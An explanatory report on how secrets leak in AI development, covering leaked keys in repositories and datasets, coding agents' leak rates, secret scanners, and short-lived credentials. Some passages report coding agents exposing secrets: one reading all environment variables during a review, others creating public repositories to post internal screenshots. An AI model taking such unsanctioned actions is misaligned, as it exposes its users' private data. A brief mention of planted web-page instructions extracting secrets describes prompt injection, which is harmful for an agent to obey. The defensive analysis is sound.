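Wiz's figure of 65% for the Forbes AI 50 comes from an unusually wide search and counts only secrets that Wiz had verified. Wiz searched the companies' own repositories, along with their full histories, deleted forks, automated build logs and gists (short snippets that GitHub users share). It also searched the personal repositories of people who worked at the companies, whom it identified partly through their followers, code contributions and accounts on other sites.

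One company with a leak had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub, while the largest company without a leak had 60 public repositories and 28 members. The sample included at most 50 companies, so each one changes the result by at least two percentage points, and the exact percentage matters less than where the secrets were. Scanning only a company's official repositories would have missed some of the secrets. In one case, employees' keys exposed the training data of many private models through an account at Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs.

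AI developers copy other people's secrets too, because they collect training data in bulk. Truffle Security searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, 187 million files totaling 7.6 petabytes, and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, spread over 6,003 datasets (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*). One was a key to an Amazon cloud account, which somebody had pasted into a chatbot along with some code. The exchange ended up in a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, which other people then copied about 18 times.

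The credentials varied widely in the harm they could do. Thousands opened databases, many of which seemed to belong to tutorials and hobby projects, and the median MongoDB database held only 2.8 megabytes. But 223 GitHub tokens let anyone holding them change code in repositories. Another secret gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data covering, by Truffle's estimate, about 3.7% of the world's population.

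### Do coding agents leak more than people?

GitGuardian found that commits Claude Code had helped to write leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2% in 2025, against a baseline of 1.5% for the rest of public GitHub. Anyone can pick these commits out automatically because Claude Code adds a line to each one naming Claude as a co-author, as *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) explains.

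GitGuardian's percentages are probably secrets per hundred commits, rather than shares of commits as the company describes them, because 28.65 million secrets divided by 1.94 billion commits also gives 1.5%. If so, a commit containing thirty keys counts thirty times.

The comparison controls for the website and the year but little else, and commit size is an obvious omission. From April onwards, the average Claude Code commit was about twice as long as a human one, and more lines mean more places where a key could appear. Dividing the 2.1-fold difference in leaks by the twofold difference in length leaves almost no difference per line. This is only a rough correction, since a thousand lines of generated boilerplate may carry less risk than a ten-line settings file.

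Other studies differ on whether agents' commits are generally larger. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), 41 commits by OpenHands, another coding agent, added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for 58 human commits from the same projects. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) matched AI-written code with human-written code and found that the AI-involved commits were smaller and more localised.

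GitGuardian's comparison also doesn't account for who was writing the code or what they were building. Over half of the developers active on GitHub in 2025 had made their first commit that year. If newcomers rely more on agents and also know less about handling keys, agents will look responsible for mistakes that newcomers would have made anyway. Agents will also look worse if developers use them more for new projects that connect to many outside services, because each connection needs a key. GitGuardian calls its baseline "human-only" in one place and a global average in another, and a global average includes code written with other AI tools.

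A fair test would compare commits from the same repository, in the same month and language, and of similar size. *Agent or Human?* (2026) built pairs like this to test whether software can recognise an agent's commits once the co-author line is removed. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect recognition, its two detectors scored 0.79 and 0.86 on Claude Code's commits in general, but only 0.54 and 0.60 on the matched pairs. The study didn't look at leaks, but it suggests that much of the difference between agents' and humans' commits lies in their size and setting, which GitGuardian didn't control for.

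The monthly figures are another reason for doubt because they don't fit the annual rate of 3.2%, or 32 secrets per 1,000 commits. Claude Code's rate peaked at 31 per 1,000 in August 2025 and fell to 13 by December, level with the human baseline. An annual average can't exceed the highest month, so GitGuardian must have counted the monthly and annual figures differently, perhaps by excluding unusually leaky repositories from one of them. December had 2.16 million of the year's roughly 7.8 million Claude Code commits, so even if every other month had matched August's peak, the annual rate would be at most about 2.6%.

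The claim that Claude Code doubles the leak rate is weakly supported and describes an early period. GitGuardian notes that the fall in the leak rate coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, and says that better models or better working habits could explain it. A change in who was using the tool could also explain it. GitGuardian warns against treating the higher rate as a simple failure of the tool, because developers decide what to accept and upload.

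Agents can increase the number of secrets a company leaks even if they are no more likely than its staff to leak one in a given commit. If agents triple the number of commits and the leak rate per commit stays the same, the number of leaks triples too.

### Keys that models write themselves

Laboratory studies avoid some of these problems by asking models for code and inspecting the result. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found 82 credentials written directly into model-generated programs. Many of the programs used Flask, a Python tool for building websites, and contained the key for signing session cookies, which keep visitors logged in. Anyone who knows that key can forge a cookie and pose as another user.

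*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reports that hard-coded credentials made up 7.2% of the weaknesses in models' Python code and 27.8% of those in their Java code. These are shares of the weaknesses, so they don't measure how many programs had a hard-coded credential.

A model in such an experiment has no real keys to reveal, so it makes up a value. The code becomes dangerous if a developer puts the program online without changing that value, or replaces it with a real key in the same line and commits the file. The studies are good evidence that models reproduce the bad habit of writing secrets into code, but they can't show how often this exposes a working credential.

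Chen and colleagues examined 17,022 skills, a random 10% of those on a large marketplace, and found hard-coded credentials in 107. About 72% of these cases had signs of AI assistance in their commit messages. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that AI tools spread the practice, but they don't report what share of the other skills were AI-assisted. If that share were also 72%, the figures would show no link between AI assistance and hard-coded credentials. It could well be high, since people who write add-ons for coding agents presumably use coding agents.

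### Agents that copy secrets into new places

The evidence is firmer for leaks in which an agent feature copies a real key. Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it may save the exact command, including any password the user typed in it, to a settings file within the project. Claude Code sets Git on that computer to ignore the file, but that setting isn't copied with the project and has no effect if somebody has already committed the file.

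Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file. Of these, 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained at least one secret, and together they held 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords. The file had been public for at least 217 days in half of the affected repositories. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets worked, but one company it contacted confirmed that its key had been live. Apiiro also reproduced the saving behaviour with the newer models Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, as would be expected, because the program around the model saves the file.

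The agent often seems to have published the file as well. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit with Claude as co-author had changed the file. People make the same mistake. A security specialist writing for ironPeak describes approving commands after a half-second glance, then finding database passwords and API keys in a settings file that was already in the repository's history. The file also gets into released software. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera, another security company, found it in 428 of about 46,500 packages on npm, the public index of JavaScript packages, and that 33 of the files held working credentials.

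Agents also copy secrets into their output. An agent that needs one setting may read the whole file that contains it, and everything it reads enters the text the model processes. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review and read all the computer's variables instead. It exposed production passwords and tokens for a personnel system, and it repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions.

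Skills can cause the same problem even when the agent reads only what it needs. Chen and colleagues found 352 skills that printed sensitive values such as login tokens, usually because a developer had added the line for testing and forgotten to remove it. In an ordinary program, the printed text would stay on the developer's screen, but an agent adds it to the model's context. A user, or an attacker who has planted instructions in a web page, can ask for it there.

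Coding agents can also copy secrets without the user seeing it happen. A researcher put a fake API key and database password in an environment file and recorded the traffic of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. The agent was uploading whole repositories to cloud storage, and the traffic contained the fake key and password unaltered, according to Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents*.

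An agent can leak a secret without leaving a trace in the code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that repository searches examine stored files, whereas an agent may expose a secret in temporary output that nobody keeps. It adds that researchers lack benchmarks for measuring such leaks under realistic conditions. Some output is saved, and InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that Apiiro also found secrets in transcripts of agent conversations that developers had saved in their public repositories.

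## How scanners find secrets, and what they miss

GitGuardian and Truffle Security counted exposed secrets with scanners, programs that read through files and flag any text that looks like a credential. Companies run similar programs on their own code, hoping to find a key before outsiders do. Keys are hard to pick out because they are strings of characters, and software contains many other strings.

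### Fixed patterns

Many services issue keys in a fixed format. For example, a key from the email service SendGrid starts with "SG.", followed by a block of 22 characters and another of 43. A regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns, can describe this format, and the scanner reports any text that matches. Little else in a program looks like a SendGrid key, so most matches are real keys or strings written as examples of one.

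*SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) describes a scanner with 134 rules of this kind. Another 52 rules cover keys without a distinctive format and apply only when a related word, such as the service's name, appears nearby. A subscription key for Microsoft's Azure API Management needs such a rule because it is 32 characters, all digits or letters from a to f, and many file hashes look the same.

Patterns can fail in ways their developers don't notice. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated keys from scanners' rules and placed them in twelve settings, such as a quoted value, a list or a web address. One open-source scanner missed every SendGrid key that ended in a hyphen. Its rule required a word boundary after the key, but regular expressions don't count a hyphen or a quotation mark as part of a word, so there is no boundary between a final hyphen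 and a closing quotation mark. If the last character is random, this affects one SendGrid key in 64.

Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, had a different fault in the version Mishra tested. For six of the nine key types it recognised, the character after the key had to come from a short list that included quotation marks and spaces but not commas or closing brackets, so it found an Amazon key in `cfg = "AKIA..."` but missed one in `f(AKIA...)`. Both scanners had passed their own tests, in which the sample keys were always in the usual position. Mishra's first repair of the hyphen rule seemed reasonable, but it made the scanner miss other SendGrid keys that the original rule had caught.

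### Entropy

Most passwords and many internal tokens follow no published format. For these, scanners measure how random a string looks, usually with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string that consists of character i, and H is in bits per character. The made-up key `x7Qp2mZ9x4Lk7RtB` has 16 characters. The characters "x" and "7" each appear twice and contribute 2/16 × 3 = 0.375 bits each. The other twelve appear once and contribute 1/16 × 4 = 0.25 bits each, so H = 2 × 0.375 + 12 × 0.25 = 3.75. The word "password" scores 2.75. At a threshold of 3.5, the default in Gorijala's scanner, the key counts as suspicious but the word does not.

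Entropy depends only on how often each character appears, so a long name with varied letters scores much like a key. The ordinary setting name `model_weights_path`, for example, scores 3.73. File fingerprints and machine-generated identifiers score as high as real secrets because they are just as random. Scanners that rely on entropy can also miss short passwords. A string's entropy can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of its length, so an 11-character password can't reach a threshold of 3.5 however random it is.

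Scanners therefore tend to combine entropy with other clues, or use it as a fallback when no pattern matches. In Mishra's tests, the fallback caught the Google Cloud keys that a pattern had missed because of a final hyphen, but labelled them medium severity instead of high. It missed the SendGrid keys because it didn't accept strings containing a dot.

### Learned classifiers and language models

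A learned classifier weighs several clues at once. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) describes one trained on artificial secrets and placeholders. Its two most useful clues were the probability that a character was a digit and the string's entropy, which overlap with the clues engineers already used.

Language models can also take account of meaning. *IssueGuard* (2026) presents a classifier built on CodeBERT, a language model for code and ordinary text, and tests it on GitHub issue reports, where developers describe bugs and paste in logs. The classifier found 92.9% of the secrets, and 92.5% of its alerts were correct. Gitleaks and TruffleHog, a scanner from Truffle Security, also found more than 90%, but only about half of their alerts were correct. The comparison comes from the classifier's developers. If the results hold for other text, the main benefit is fewer false alarms, since the older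 tools missed few secrets in this test.

In *Argus* (2025), language-model agents examine the suspected key, then the surrounding text, then the places where the rest of the project refers to it. The last step helps with files such as private keys, which can look genuine even if only a test program uses them.

Checking a possible secret with a model means giving the model at least part of it, so a company that uses an outside model may be sending its keys to another company. Gorijala's scanner can use a model on the user's own machine instead. It uses the model only to check whether a finding is real, and fixed rules set the severity so that the rating doesn't change between runs.

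### Rare secrets and the value of checking

False alarms matter so much because real secrets are rare. Suppose a codebase contains 1,000,000 strings, including 100 secrets. A scanner with 90% recall (the share of real secrets it finds) raises 90 true alerts. If it flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless strings, it raises about 1,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%. An engineer has to read about twelve alerts, on average, to find one secret, and may well start dismissing them unread. For half the alerts to be correct, the scanner would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%, or one harmless string in 11,000.

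To verify a key, the scanner sends the issuing service a harmless request, such as asking which account the key belongs to, and marks the key as verified if the service accepts it. Fingerprints and placeholders fail this check, so nearly all of the 1,000 false alerts disappear.

Some real secrets also fail verification. A scanner may find a database password without the server's address, or the server may refuse connections from outside. An Amazon access key has two parts, and the scanner needs both to test it. GitGuardian's data suggest that a company acting only on verified secrets would overlook 46% of critical ones. If the same share applied to the 90 true alerts in the example, verification would discard 41 real secrets along with the false alarms, leaving 49 of the original 100.

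A company can recover some of these by running the scanner inside its own network, where it can try internal passwords. The company can also use verification to decide which alerts to handle first, without discarding the rest. In the example, engineers would replace the 49 verified keys immediately and leave the other 1,041 alerts to a classifier or a slower review.

### What the comparisons measure

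Published scores for the same scanner vary widely. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) compared nine tools. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision at 75%, Gitleaks reached 46%, and five tools were below 7%. Newer tests give quite different results for tools such as TruffleHog, though its version and settings also varied between tests.

| Test | Material | TruffleHog's precision | TruffleHog's recall |
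|---|---|---|---|
| *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* | Real leaked secrets | 6% | 31% and 52% in two separate counts |
| *IssueGuard* | GitHub issue reports | About 50% | Over 90% |
| Mishra | 400 generated keys, 700 harmless lines and strings | 100% | 60% |
| Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything* | 194 real credentials in web applications | 90% | 37% |

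Mishra's test put TruffleHog at a disadvantage by placing one key in each file and running it with verification off. In a separate trial, TruffleHog's detection rate rose from 67% for isolated keys to 100% when a file held several credentials. Each scanner in Mishra's test found either all or none of the keys of a given type, so the 400 keys amount to only ten independent observations. Mishra, who wrote one of the three scanners, concluded that the data couldn't support a ranking.

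False-alarm results also depend on the harmless text used in the test. On the 700 harmless samples, Mishra's scanner raised 17 false alarms and the other scanners raised none. On real code from three outside projects, it raised the fewest, with 10 compared with 12 for Gitleaks and 27 for TruffleHog.

Gorijala tested nine scanners on the code that one organisation's web applications sent to visitors' browsers. Gorijala's own scanner did best, finding 77.8% of the credentials, and 86.3% of its alerts were correct. Another, SecretFinder, raised 63 correct alerts and 1,402 false ones. The false alerts arose largely because file fingerprints and other build details matched its patterns.

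The winner's lead depends heavily on which types of credentials this organisation happened to use. Nearly half of the 194 credentials were Azure subscription keys or encrypted settings, and TruffleHog found none of either. Gorijala acknowledges in *SecretSifter* that some of the scanner's rules were developed with these types in mind. The two papers also report identical counts for the other eight scanners but describe their settings differently. In one, Gorijala gave four of them six extra rules, and in the other all eight ran with default settings, so it is unclear which settings produced the scores.

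Even combined, the nine scanners missed 27 of the 194 credentials, or 13.9%. An analyst found those by reading the code. The real gap may be larger, since the test set can't include a credential overlooked by both the analyst and the language model used to build it.

Outsiders can't repeat this test because Gorijala can't publish an organisation's real credentials. Most researchers in this field face the same problem. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) identifies only one public benchmark, CredData, which contains 11,408 files.

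### When to scan

A scan on the developer's machine before a commit can keep a key out of the repository's history. But somebody has to install the scanner on every machine, and a developer can usually skip the scan. A coding agent with the developer's access can often skip it too.

The next chance to catch a secret is at upload. GitHub's push protection checks incoming code and refuses it if it contains a recognised secret, so the developer can remove the secret from the commits before anyone else sees it. According to GitHub's *What is push protection?*, the check covers uploads from the command line, the website and the API. For agents that connect through GitHub's MCP server, it covers only public repositories.

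Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Push Protection* explains that push protection looks only for well-defined patterns, because a false alarm stops somebody's work. An ordinary password may therefore get through. Users with permission can also override a block, and GitHub then raises an alert, records the event and emails the owners, according to GitHub's *About push protection for repositories and organizations*. GitHub also doesn't block a secret that already has an alert in the same repository, so if nobody deals with the alert, people can keep uploading new copies.

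By the time the build pipeline runs, the key is in the shared repository and colleagues may have copied it. A scan at this stage can still keep the key out of the released package if it covers the finished files as well as the source. The finished files need scanning because build tools such as webpack, which bundles code for web pages, can add settings that were never in the repository. Gorijala found working credentials in 113 of about 2,000 web applications and similar assets, all of which had passed the organisation's earlier checks.

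Scanning the public web comes last. It can't prevent exposure, but it can shorten the exposure if the owner or the issuing service revokes the leaked key.

### Secrets that aren't text in a code file

Scanners that search code for suspicious strings can miss credentials in other forms. Chen and colleagues point out that existing detectors do not cover secrets that agent skills print as they run, or passwords written in a skill's plain-language instructions.

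Images are even harder to scan. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported that coding agents had placed more than 13,000 internal images in public GitHub repositories. The images came from 343 companies, according to Corvin (2026) in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, though "tech" is a loose description because they include a manufacturer and a travel company. One of the companies was a frontier AI developer, which Glow didn't name.

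Developers had asked the agents to change a screen and show reviewers the result, but GitHub's tool for attaching images worked only in a browser, and the agents worked from the command line. So some created a public repository and put the screenshots there. Glow reproduced this with Claude Code running Opus 5 on a test version of the game Minesweeper. At one software company, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a skill and used it to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features that were weeks or months from release.

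Scanners read only text, according to Glow, so they miss secrets shown in images. A scanner could extract the text from each image first, and might then find an API key. But Glow's examples are mostly customer records and unreleased features, which have no key format to match and no issuing service to check them with. Many companies wouldn't have scanned these repositories anyway, because in 93% of cases the repository was under an employee's own username. Glow, which sells security software for employees' computers, advises companies to search the public accounts of everyone who contributes to their private code, including people who have left.

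GitHub (2026) had already begun letting users attach images from the command line on 1 September, which removed the original obstacle. This change probably prevented more leaks of this kind than any scanner could have, at least among agents that have the updated tool and no saved skill based on the old method.

### Scanning as part of a design

A company that issues internal keys can make them easier to find by giving them all a distinctive prefix and adding that pattern to push protection, which accepts custom rules. Scanning can also check whether staff follow other parts of the design. For example, if programs are supposed to request temporary credentials, a permanent key in the code points to a program that still needs converting.

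A clean scan is weak evidence that code contains no secrets. If a company that would otherwise expose 50 credentials a year ran all nine scanners in Gorijala's test, about seven would still leak at the test's combined miss rate. The harm would depend on how long those credentials remained valid and what they gave access to.

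## Credentials that expire and credentials that do not

An outsider can use a leaked credential from the moment they find it until it stops working. The developer can't control when someone finds it, but can decide in advance when it expires.

### The usable window

A static credential has no expiry date, so it works until somebody disables it. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, issues static access keys, which the security company Tenable describes as essentially permanent. The owner of a rotated credential replaces it on a schedule, for example every 90 days. A short-lived credential expires within minutes or hours.

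The same formula covers all three, with times counted from the leak:

usable window = (expiry or revocation, whichever comes first) − (time the attacker finds the credential)

Suppose an attacker finds a static key 4 minutes after it leaks, and the company revokes it 7 hours after the leak. The attacker can use the key for 6 hours and 56 minutes. With a 15-minute token issued at the moment of the leak, the same attacker would have 11 minutes. If the token expires before the attacker finds it, the attacker can't use it at all, however long it stays in an old commit.

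Eleven minutes can still be long enough for an attacker to do harm. At one gigabyte a second, they could copy 660 gigabytes, compared with about 25 terabytes in the longer window.

Even with regular rotation, a stolen key can work for weeks. If a thief copies a key at a random point in a 90-day cycle, it will work for another 45 days on average, provided the owner disables it when the cycle ends. AWS lets each user hold two keys at once, so programs can switch to the new one before the old one stops working. If an engineer forgets to disable the old key, both keep working.

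### How quickly strangers try a leaked key

Several researchers have measured how attackers use leaked keys by planting AWS keys in public and recording each use. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) put one key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories, then made the repositories public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) put keys in the settings files of a test server that resembled exposed AI infrastructure. Truffle Security compared three code-hosting sites, and ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports a similar comparison by Cybenari.

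| Experiment | Place | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codatus | GitHub | 75 keys | First use 6 minutes after a repository became public; most first visits at about 8 minutes |
| Cybenari, reported by ThreatDown | GitHub, PyPI and npm | One reported time per site | First use after 127, 119 and 60 seconds respectively |
| Truffle Security | GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket | Three public repositories | 43 uses on GitHub and 2 on GitLab in the first hour; none on Bitbucket in 48 hours |
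| CyberDesserts | Test server | Seven cases over five days | First use 30 to 105 seconds after a stranger read the key in six cases, and 37 minutes in the other |

These times aren't directly comparable. Codatus measured from when a repository became public, so its times include how long strangers took to notice. CyberDesserts measured only from when somebody read the file. The samples are also small, and all but Codatus's are too small to give a reliable average for any site.

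The first person to use a leaked key may not be a criminal. A researcher at the SANS Internet Storm Center posted AWS keys on GitHub and received alerts within minutes, almost all caused by one company. In the Codatus experiment, a single operation made 126 of the 139 recorded uses, and it only checked that the keys worked. Another eight came from somebody running the TruffleHog scanner. Only one visitor went further, using five requests to list the account's servers and databases. CyberDesserts saw a more determined visitor, who spent six minutes testing whether a key could reach storage, email and notification services.

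Making the repository private again did not stop people from using keys they had already copied, and Codatus recorded 38 such uses. AWS removed the keys' most dangerous permissions after an automatic report from GitHub, but this took between 4.5 and 9 hours. However, outsiders tried keys from at most 42 of the 75 repositories, and none reached the ones that were public for only 60 seconds.

A token would have to expire less than half a minute after leaking to stop the fastest attempts to use it, and few programs could work with a lifetime that short. But a token's lifetime starts when a service issues it, often well before it leaks. If a build receives a token in its first step and publishes it in a file 20 minutes later, a 15-minute token will already have expired, but a one-hour token will have 40 minutes left, plenty of time for an automated scanner to find it. Lifetimes of a few minutes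 therefore suit credentials that might end up in a published file, although they don't help much against an attacker who already has access to the machine.

### Keys that work for years

Static keys often keep working for years after they leak. In a set of leaked secrets that were valid in 2022, GitGuardian found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% still worked a year later. At that rate, it would take nearly eight more years for half of the remaining secrets to stop working. According to eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026), Truffle Security rechecked 10,616 complete pairs of leaked AWS keys in 2026 and found that 9,308 (88%) still worked, including 768 that gave full control of a company's cloud account. These pairs came from a larger collection of 64,024 keys, so the 88% rate may not apply to leaked keys in general.

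One reason is that people delete the file and think they have dealt with the problem. Ayrey reports that in more than half the cases where developers removed a file containing a secret, they never replaced the key.

An expiry date doesn't help if it is decades away. In 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published code on GitHub with a link for downloading image-recognition models from Azure, the company's cloud service. The link contained a signed token that worked for anyone who had it. Visitors needed only the models, but the token let them read, change and delete files anywhere in the storage account. The account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

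The token was originally due to expire in October 2021, but somebody extended it to October 2051. Wiz found the link in June 2023, and Microsoft revoked the token two days after Wiz reported it. Wiz disclosed the case that September. A stranger who found the token on the first day could have used it for almost three years, compared with under 15 months if the original expiry date had been kept.

A 15-minute link wouldn't have worked here, because the researchers wanted people to keep downloading the models. They could have put the models in a separate public storage account, where visitors wouldn't have needed a token and a long-lasting link would have exposed nothing else.

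### Secrets managers and the first secret

Programs that need private data can get their credentials from a secrets manager, a service that stores credentials centrally. The code contains only the credential's name. When the program starts, it requests the current value from the manager and keeps it in memory. Keeping credentials in one place makes them quick to replace.

Some secrets managers can create credentials on request. When a program requests access to a database, for example, the manager might create an account with a random password, give the program the details and delete the account an hour later. *Why You Need a Faster Secrets Rotation Strategy*, published by HashiCorp, which sells a secrets manager, recommends these "dynamic secrets" over long-lived keys. If each program has its own password, investigators can also tell which program a leaked password came from.

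A secrets manager has to verify which program is requesting a credential. If the program proves its identity with a stored password, that password becomes the "first secret", and anyone who copies it can obtain every credential the manager would give that program. Demirkapi's *Secrets and Shadows* describes this problem in AWS, where programs running outside Amazon's cloud still needed a long-lived key to obtain short-lived ones.

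A system designed to remove keys can still rely on a secret for the first login. WSO2's *Authenticate Agents with their own Agent ID to Claude API* explains how an AI agent can use Anthropic's models without a permanent Anthropic key. The agent logs in to WSO2's identity server with an ID and a secret, then uses the server's reply to get a short-lived token from Anthropic. A thief who copied the agent's secret could follow the same steps to get a token.

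With workload identity, a program doesn't need a password or other first secret, because the platform that starts it signs a statement identifying it. A cluster can do this because it already has a record of which job it started and on which machine.

### How a training job reads its data

Suppose a training job needs a private collection of speech recordings. With workload identity, it could get access as follows:

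1. Before the job runs, an engineer gives the storage service a rule: a program that the cluster identifies as `speech-training` may read the folder `speech-data`.
2. The cluster starts the job and gives it a signed statement. This names the cluster, the job and the service the statement is for, and expires in ten minutes.
3. The job sends the statement to the storage service.
4. The service uses the cluster's public key to check the signature, then compares the details with the rule.
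5. If they match, the service returns an access token that can read the folder for one hour. Engineers call steps 3 to 5 a token exchange.
6. The job reads the recordings and repeats the exchange shortly before each token expires. A three-week run needs about 500 tokens.
7. When the job finishes, the cluster stops giving it statements, and the last token expires within an hour.

Someone who steals the code learns the folder's name and perhaps the rule, but can't use either to read the recordings, because they can't sign a statement without the cluster's private key. Someone who can start jobs on the cluster under the name `speech-training` can still get a token, so the company has to control who may do that.

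Anthropic offers customers a similar exchange for programs that use its models, and made it generally available in June 2026, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). Customers can set token lifetimes from 60 seconds to 24 hours, with a default of one hour, according to Anthropic's technical guide, *Workload Identity Federation*. A token can't last more than twice the remaining life of the identity statement used to obtain it, except that every token lasts at least 60 seconds. If a customer sets a one-hour lifetime but the statement has five minutes left, the program gets a ten-minute token.

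Anthropic's software tries to replace a token two minutes before it expires. If that fails, it keeps using the old token, and it reports an error only if it still can't get a new one with 30 seconds left. The drawback of short lifetimes is that a program can lose access when the service that issues its tokens is down, whereas a program with a static key doesn't depend on that service.

Customers who switch can easily leave their old keys in use, because Anthropic's software looks for a static key before it tries the exchange. A program with both will continue to use the static key. The guide tells customers to remove the key from every place that supplies it, check that the program uses the exchange, and then delete the key from their account. By default, the token from the exchange has the same access as an ordinary API key, so customers have to limit its access separately.

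Large developers run programs on several clouds and on their own clusters, each of which identifies programs differently. SPIFFE is an open standard that gives these programs names in a common format, along with signed documents that prove their identity. A training job on the company's own cluster can then identify itself to a service elsewhere without a password for each pair of systems. Anthropic's exchange accepts SPIFFE identities and those from the main cloud providers.

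### How a build job publishes a package

A build job can use the same kind of exchange to publish a package. Developers used to give it a permanent token for an index such as PyPI or npm. Under trusted publishing, the job gets a temporary one through OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* explains the process, which works like this for a project that uses GitHub's build service, GitHub Actions:

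1. The project's maintainer logs in to PyPI and registers the repository and workflow that may publish the package. A workflow is a file of instructions for an automated job.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token that names the repository and workflow.
3. The job sends this token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and looks for a matching registration.
4. PyPI returns an upload token that lasts 15 minutes and works only for projects that registered this workflow.
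5. The job uploads the package.

An attacker who knows everything written in the identity token still can't forge one without GitHub's private key, as Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) points out. The workflow file can therefore be public.

PyPI issues its own token instead of accepting GitHub's identity token directly, which makes leaks easier to handle. All PyPI tokens start with "pypi-", so GitHub's scanner can recognise one in public code and report it to PyPI, which revokes it automatically. Identity tokens have no such prefix and look mostly like random characters.

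If a maintainer deletes their GitHub account, a stranger could take the old username and create a repository with the same name as the original. PyPI protects against this by checking the account's permanent ID number. It doesn't have the same protection for GitLab, another code-hosting service, according to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*.

The registration itself doesn't expire. It belongs to the project, so it stays in place after the person who created it leaves. PyPI advises projects to review their registrations whenever a maintainer leaves. Otherwise, a former colleague who still controls a registered repository could keep getting new 15-minute tokens.

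PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023. Several other indexes have since adopted it, including npm in July 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). A project also needs a build service that supports trusted publishing. LiteLLM, an AI gateway, was using CircleCI when attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026. PyPI's list of supported services after the attack didn't include CircleCI, but CircleCI has since begun offering trusted publishing as a preview, described in its *Publish to PyPI using OIDC trusted publishing*.

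### Tokens that work on only one machine

Most of these tokens work for anyone who holds a copy. A service can prevent this by tying a token to a private key on one machine. The machine creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one in a security chip and sends the public one when it requests a token. The service records a fingerprint of the public key in the token. The machine must then sign each request with its private key, which a thief with only a copy of the token can't do.

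This prevents a thief from using the token on another computer. Malware on the original machine can still get the chip to sign its requests, just as the legitimate program does.

As a simpler measure, Anthropic's token exchange by default accepts an identity statement only once if it carries a unique ID. This prevents a thief who finds a used statement in a log from exchanging it for a new token. If the thief uses the statement before the legitimate program does, the thief still gets a token, but the program's own attempt then fails, which may alert somebody.

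### Malware that steals live tokens

A large part of the damage in recent attacks on software packages came from credentials that still worked days or months after the theft. The main objection to relying on short lifetimes is that malware on a build machine can take a token while it still works, or request a new one in the program's name, and some of the harm in these attacks happened this way.

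In September 2025 a worm (malware that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud reached npm through maintainers' stolen accounts. It added a script to their packages, which ran on the computer of anyone who installed them. The script collected credentials and used any npm publishing tokens it found to infect more packages. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 infected packages.

Shai-Hulud 2, the second version, followed on 24 November. Build machines made up 59% of the infected machines that GitGuardian studied. The stolen material included 33,185 different secrets, of which 3,760 still worked when GitGuardian tested them. More than 60% of the leaked npm tokens were still valid on 1 December, a week after the attack, according to IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* (2025).

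Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* reports that by 28 December, owners or platforms had revoked over 90% of the npm tokens but only about half of the cloud credentials. More than 200 keys for AI services such as OpenAI and Gemini still worked. One-hour credentials stolen on the first day would have expired weeks earlier.

That delay probably contributed to a $7 million theft. In late December, somebody published a malicious update to the browser extension of Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency app, and stole the money from its users. The company says it is highly confident that the theft was related to Shai-Hulud. Wiz had found Trust Wallet's credentials in the data stolen in November, including a GitHub token with administrative powers and credentials for the Chrome Web Store. The store credentials included a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new short-lived tokens.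 A company whose tokens last an hour can therefore still be exposed for months if it stores the refresh token with them.

After the first wave, GitHub planned to limit npm publishing tokens to seven days. That would help against attackers who save stolen tokens for later, a risk that GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) describes. But it wouldn't stop a worm that uses each token as soon as it finds it. Expiry also doesn't remove the malware, so a machine that is still infected can keep supplying the thief with fresh credentials. For a month after the second outbreak, Wiz saw 100 to 200 new repositories of stolen data every day, mostly because of one infected extension for code editors.

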